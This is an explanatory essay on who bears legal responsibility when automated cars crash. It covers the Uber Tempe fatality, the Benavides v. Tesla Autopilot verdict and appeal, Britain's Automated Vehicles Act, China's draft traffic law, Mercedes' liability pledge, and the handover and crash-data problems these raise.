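A driver using a Level 2 system is in much the same legal position as a doctor who accepts a program's advice. She can overrule the car at any moment, so she still has a duty to drive safely. But if a Level 3 car hits someone while its driver is reading a book, as the manufacturer allows, it would be unfair to blame the driver for not seeing the person. Zheng Zhifeng, a Chinese law professor quoted by China Youth Daily, argues that rules based on a driver's fault no longer fit once the system is driving.

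Only a legislature or a court can change who is legally responsible, not an engineering standard, and it may do so for some purposes and not others. Suppose a Level 3 car speeds through roadworks and kills a worker. The police may want to fine someone for speeding, the worker's family will want compensation, and a prosecutor may consider charging someone with causing the death. A country could fine the manufacturer for speeding and still leave the driver open to prosecution for the death.

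### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish applied the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Their taking the blame protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

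The term combines a claim about control with a claim about blame, and each needs its own evidence. Someone may have had ample power to prevent an accident and still receive more than her share of the blame.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat alone behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

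The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time it changed the label, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The car began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

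Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Vasquez, the car's operator, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from its in-car cameras. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors. Herzberg, the pedestrian, crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and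 Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's claim about control fits this case poorly, because Vasquez could brake and had a clear duty to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Her claim about blame fits better. Uber paid compensation, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, even though the company had chosen the braking delay, the single operator and the lax supervision. One could defend that result because criminal law requires personal fault, which is easier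 to prove against an operator using a phone than against a company whose mistakes many employees shared. But if prosecutors usually reason this way, they will usually charge the operator rather than the company.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, a trained employee testing an experimental car, George McGee was an ordinary owner. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home in Florida in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

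Before trial, the judge set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), and many of them count against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and he knew the car would not stop for stop signs. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him 11 seconds at his speed.

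Other facts count against Tesla. Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on a two-lane rural road, although the owner's manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert or brake. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

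In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had to pay 33% of the $129 million total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

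The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, the year by which Florida law judges the design. It also argues that punishing Tesla for omitting extra safety features would discourage companies from offering any.

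The first argument is weaker than it looks, because General Motors had sold a Level 2 system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped freeways since 2017. A rare feature can still be a reasonable alternative design. Tesla's argument about causation is stronger, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that a software boundary would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

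McGee had more control than the people Elish described, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But it also held Tesla partly responsible because of its design. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla can no longer count on persuading juries by blaming the driver.

### The Benavides appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending there.

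Much of the argument is about the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to them because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company with less than half the fault could still have behaved recklessly.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the $243 million judgment against Tesla, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If the court counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million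 and the award could stand.

### Britain's immunity for the user in charge

Benavides took more than four years to reach a verdict, and the jury's division of fault does not establish how much blame the next driver would bear. Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone sitting where she could take control while an authorised system drives. She commits no offence for how the car drives, and this immunity covers even causing death by dangerous driving.

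She is still the driver for other purposes. Police could prosecute her for being drunk, for example, because the immunity does not cover her own condition. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a car she has tampered with so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

Each authorised car must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. After a traffic violation, the government can suspend the car's authorisation, and the company may face financial penalties. But the criminal offences that apply to companies mainly concern false or missing safety information. If a company has been honest and its car still kills someone, it is possible that nobody will be guilty of a driving crime. That may be the right result when nobody acted badly, but bereaved families may find it hard to accept.

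An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation for victims. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that it is in force. If a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect first.

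The immunity is not yet in force. The official text of the Act, updated to 11 June 2026, gives no start date for it, and the government aims to put the whole Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and consultation on a draft ran until September 2026.

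Some other parts have taken effect or have a start date. New rules on tampering with driving software began in January 2026, and permits for automated passenger services became available in May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The marketing rule should help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that was partly at issue in Benavides.

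### China's draft traffic law

China's legislature gave a revised road traffic safety law its first reading on 25 August 2026 and published the draft for comment three days later. Chinese bills usually have three readings, about two months apart, so the draft would not normally become law before late December.

The draft holds the manufacturer or importer responsible if an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its system is active. A company that thinks its system had nothing to do with the violation must prove it, the Beijing News reports. Companies must also prevent the system from switching on outside the conditions it was designed to operate in. A car with only driver assistance falls under the ordinary rules, so its driver remains responsible.

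The rule about violations does not determine who compensates victims. The draft requires compulsory insurance for automated cars but leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. According to 武, the 2023 pilot rules make the organisation using the cars the main party responsible for accidents and require it to carry at least 5 million yuan of insurance. China's criminal law determines criminal guilt.

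### What Mercedes promised

Mercedes-Benz offered to take responsibility without waiting for a law like Britain's. In 2022 the magazine Road & Track reported that the company would accept legal responsibility for how its cars drove while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was active.

A promise like this can reassure customers and make it harder for the company to blame them later, but it cannot bind a prosecutor or change who has committed a traffic offence. In Germany, the owner of a car is generally liable for the harm it does, whoever was driving, and the owner's insurer pays, so the promise made less difference to victims than it might seem. It would mainly affect whether the insurer could recover its money from Mercedes.

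| | Traffic violations | Compensation | Serious crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Driver immune once the 2024 rules start; company faces penalties | Insurer pays first, then may claim from the maker | Driver immune for how the car drives |
| China's draft | Maker or importer answers | Compulsory insurance, details undecided | Left to criminal law |
| Mercedes' promise | No change | Company accepts responsibility for the system's driving | No change |

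### A crash seconds after a takeover request

These rules are easiest to apply when the car has been driving itself for several minutes and nobody has touched the wheel, and hardest during a handover. Suppose a driver is reading when her Level 3 car reaches unexpected roadworks and signals her to take over, and a crash happens four seconds later. Under the UN regulation, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the signal before it begins an emergency stop.

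The British Act would protect her if she had not yet touched the controls. It gives her a "transition period" to respond, during which the car must continue to drive safely and legally.

Suppose instead that she grabbed the wheel after three seconds, swerved around a barrier and hit a motorcycle. Although she was driving when she hit it, she keeps her immunity if the collision resulted from something the car did earlier and her driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A fair court would treat the one second she had at the wheel as one of those circumstances. If the road had been clear and she had simply steered into the motorcycle, the car's earlier driving would not excuse her.

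If she ignored the request until the transition period ended, her immunity would end too. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) say the car must give a further signal at that point to let her know. She could then face prosecution as the driver even though she had never touched the wheel. But the car must also deal safely with a driver who fails to respond. If it failed to do so and that failure caused the offence, she would be immune again.

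The British approach is sound because it considers who caused the danger, as well as who had control at the instant of impact. Under a rule based only on that instant, a manufacturer could avoid liability if its system switched off just before a crash. The American road safety regulator reported in 2022 that, in 16 Tesla crashes it examined, Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than a second before impact. 武 reports that people in the Chinese car industry expect last-moment disengagement to be a difficult problem for the new law.

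In the Benavides crash, Autopilot switched off and showed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 miles an hour, the car covered about 46 metres in that time. Even if McGee had been looking at the screen and braked instantly at 6 m/s², he would have needed about 64 metres to stop. The alert came too late for him to stop, so the case for blaming him depends on the 11 seconds in which he could have seen the junction.

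### What the recorded data must show

To decide a handover case, a court needs to know when the system was on, when and how it signaled the driver to take over, and when she first steered or braked. It also needs to know what the sensors had detected by then, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and whether the driver was awake and in her seat. A record showing only that the system was off at the moment of impact would omit most of this information.

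UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or begins an emergency manoeuvre, but only to the whole second. If the record shows three seconds between a takeover request and the driver's response, the true gap could be anywhere between two and four seconds. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 70 metres in two seconds and 145 metres in four. A court would need finer data to judge whether the driver reacted reasonably.

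The manufacturer usually holds the crash data and may have a stake in the result. According to Electrek, the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. China's draft would let the police obtain a car's data after an accident. In Britain, the government may require companies to share information with insurers and public authorities.

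When the data is missing or unclear, the result may depend on who has to prove what. A British driver who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which may be impossible without the company's records. If she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. China's draft places the burden on the company that built or imported the car. The company therefore has a reason to keep good records, since it would struggle to clear its system of a violation without them.
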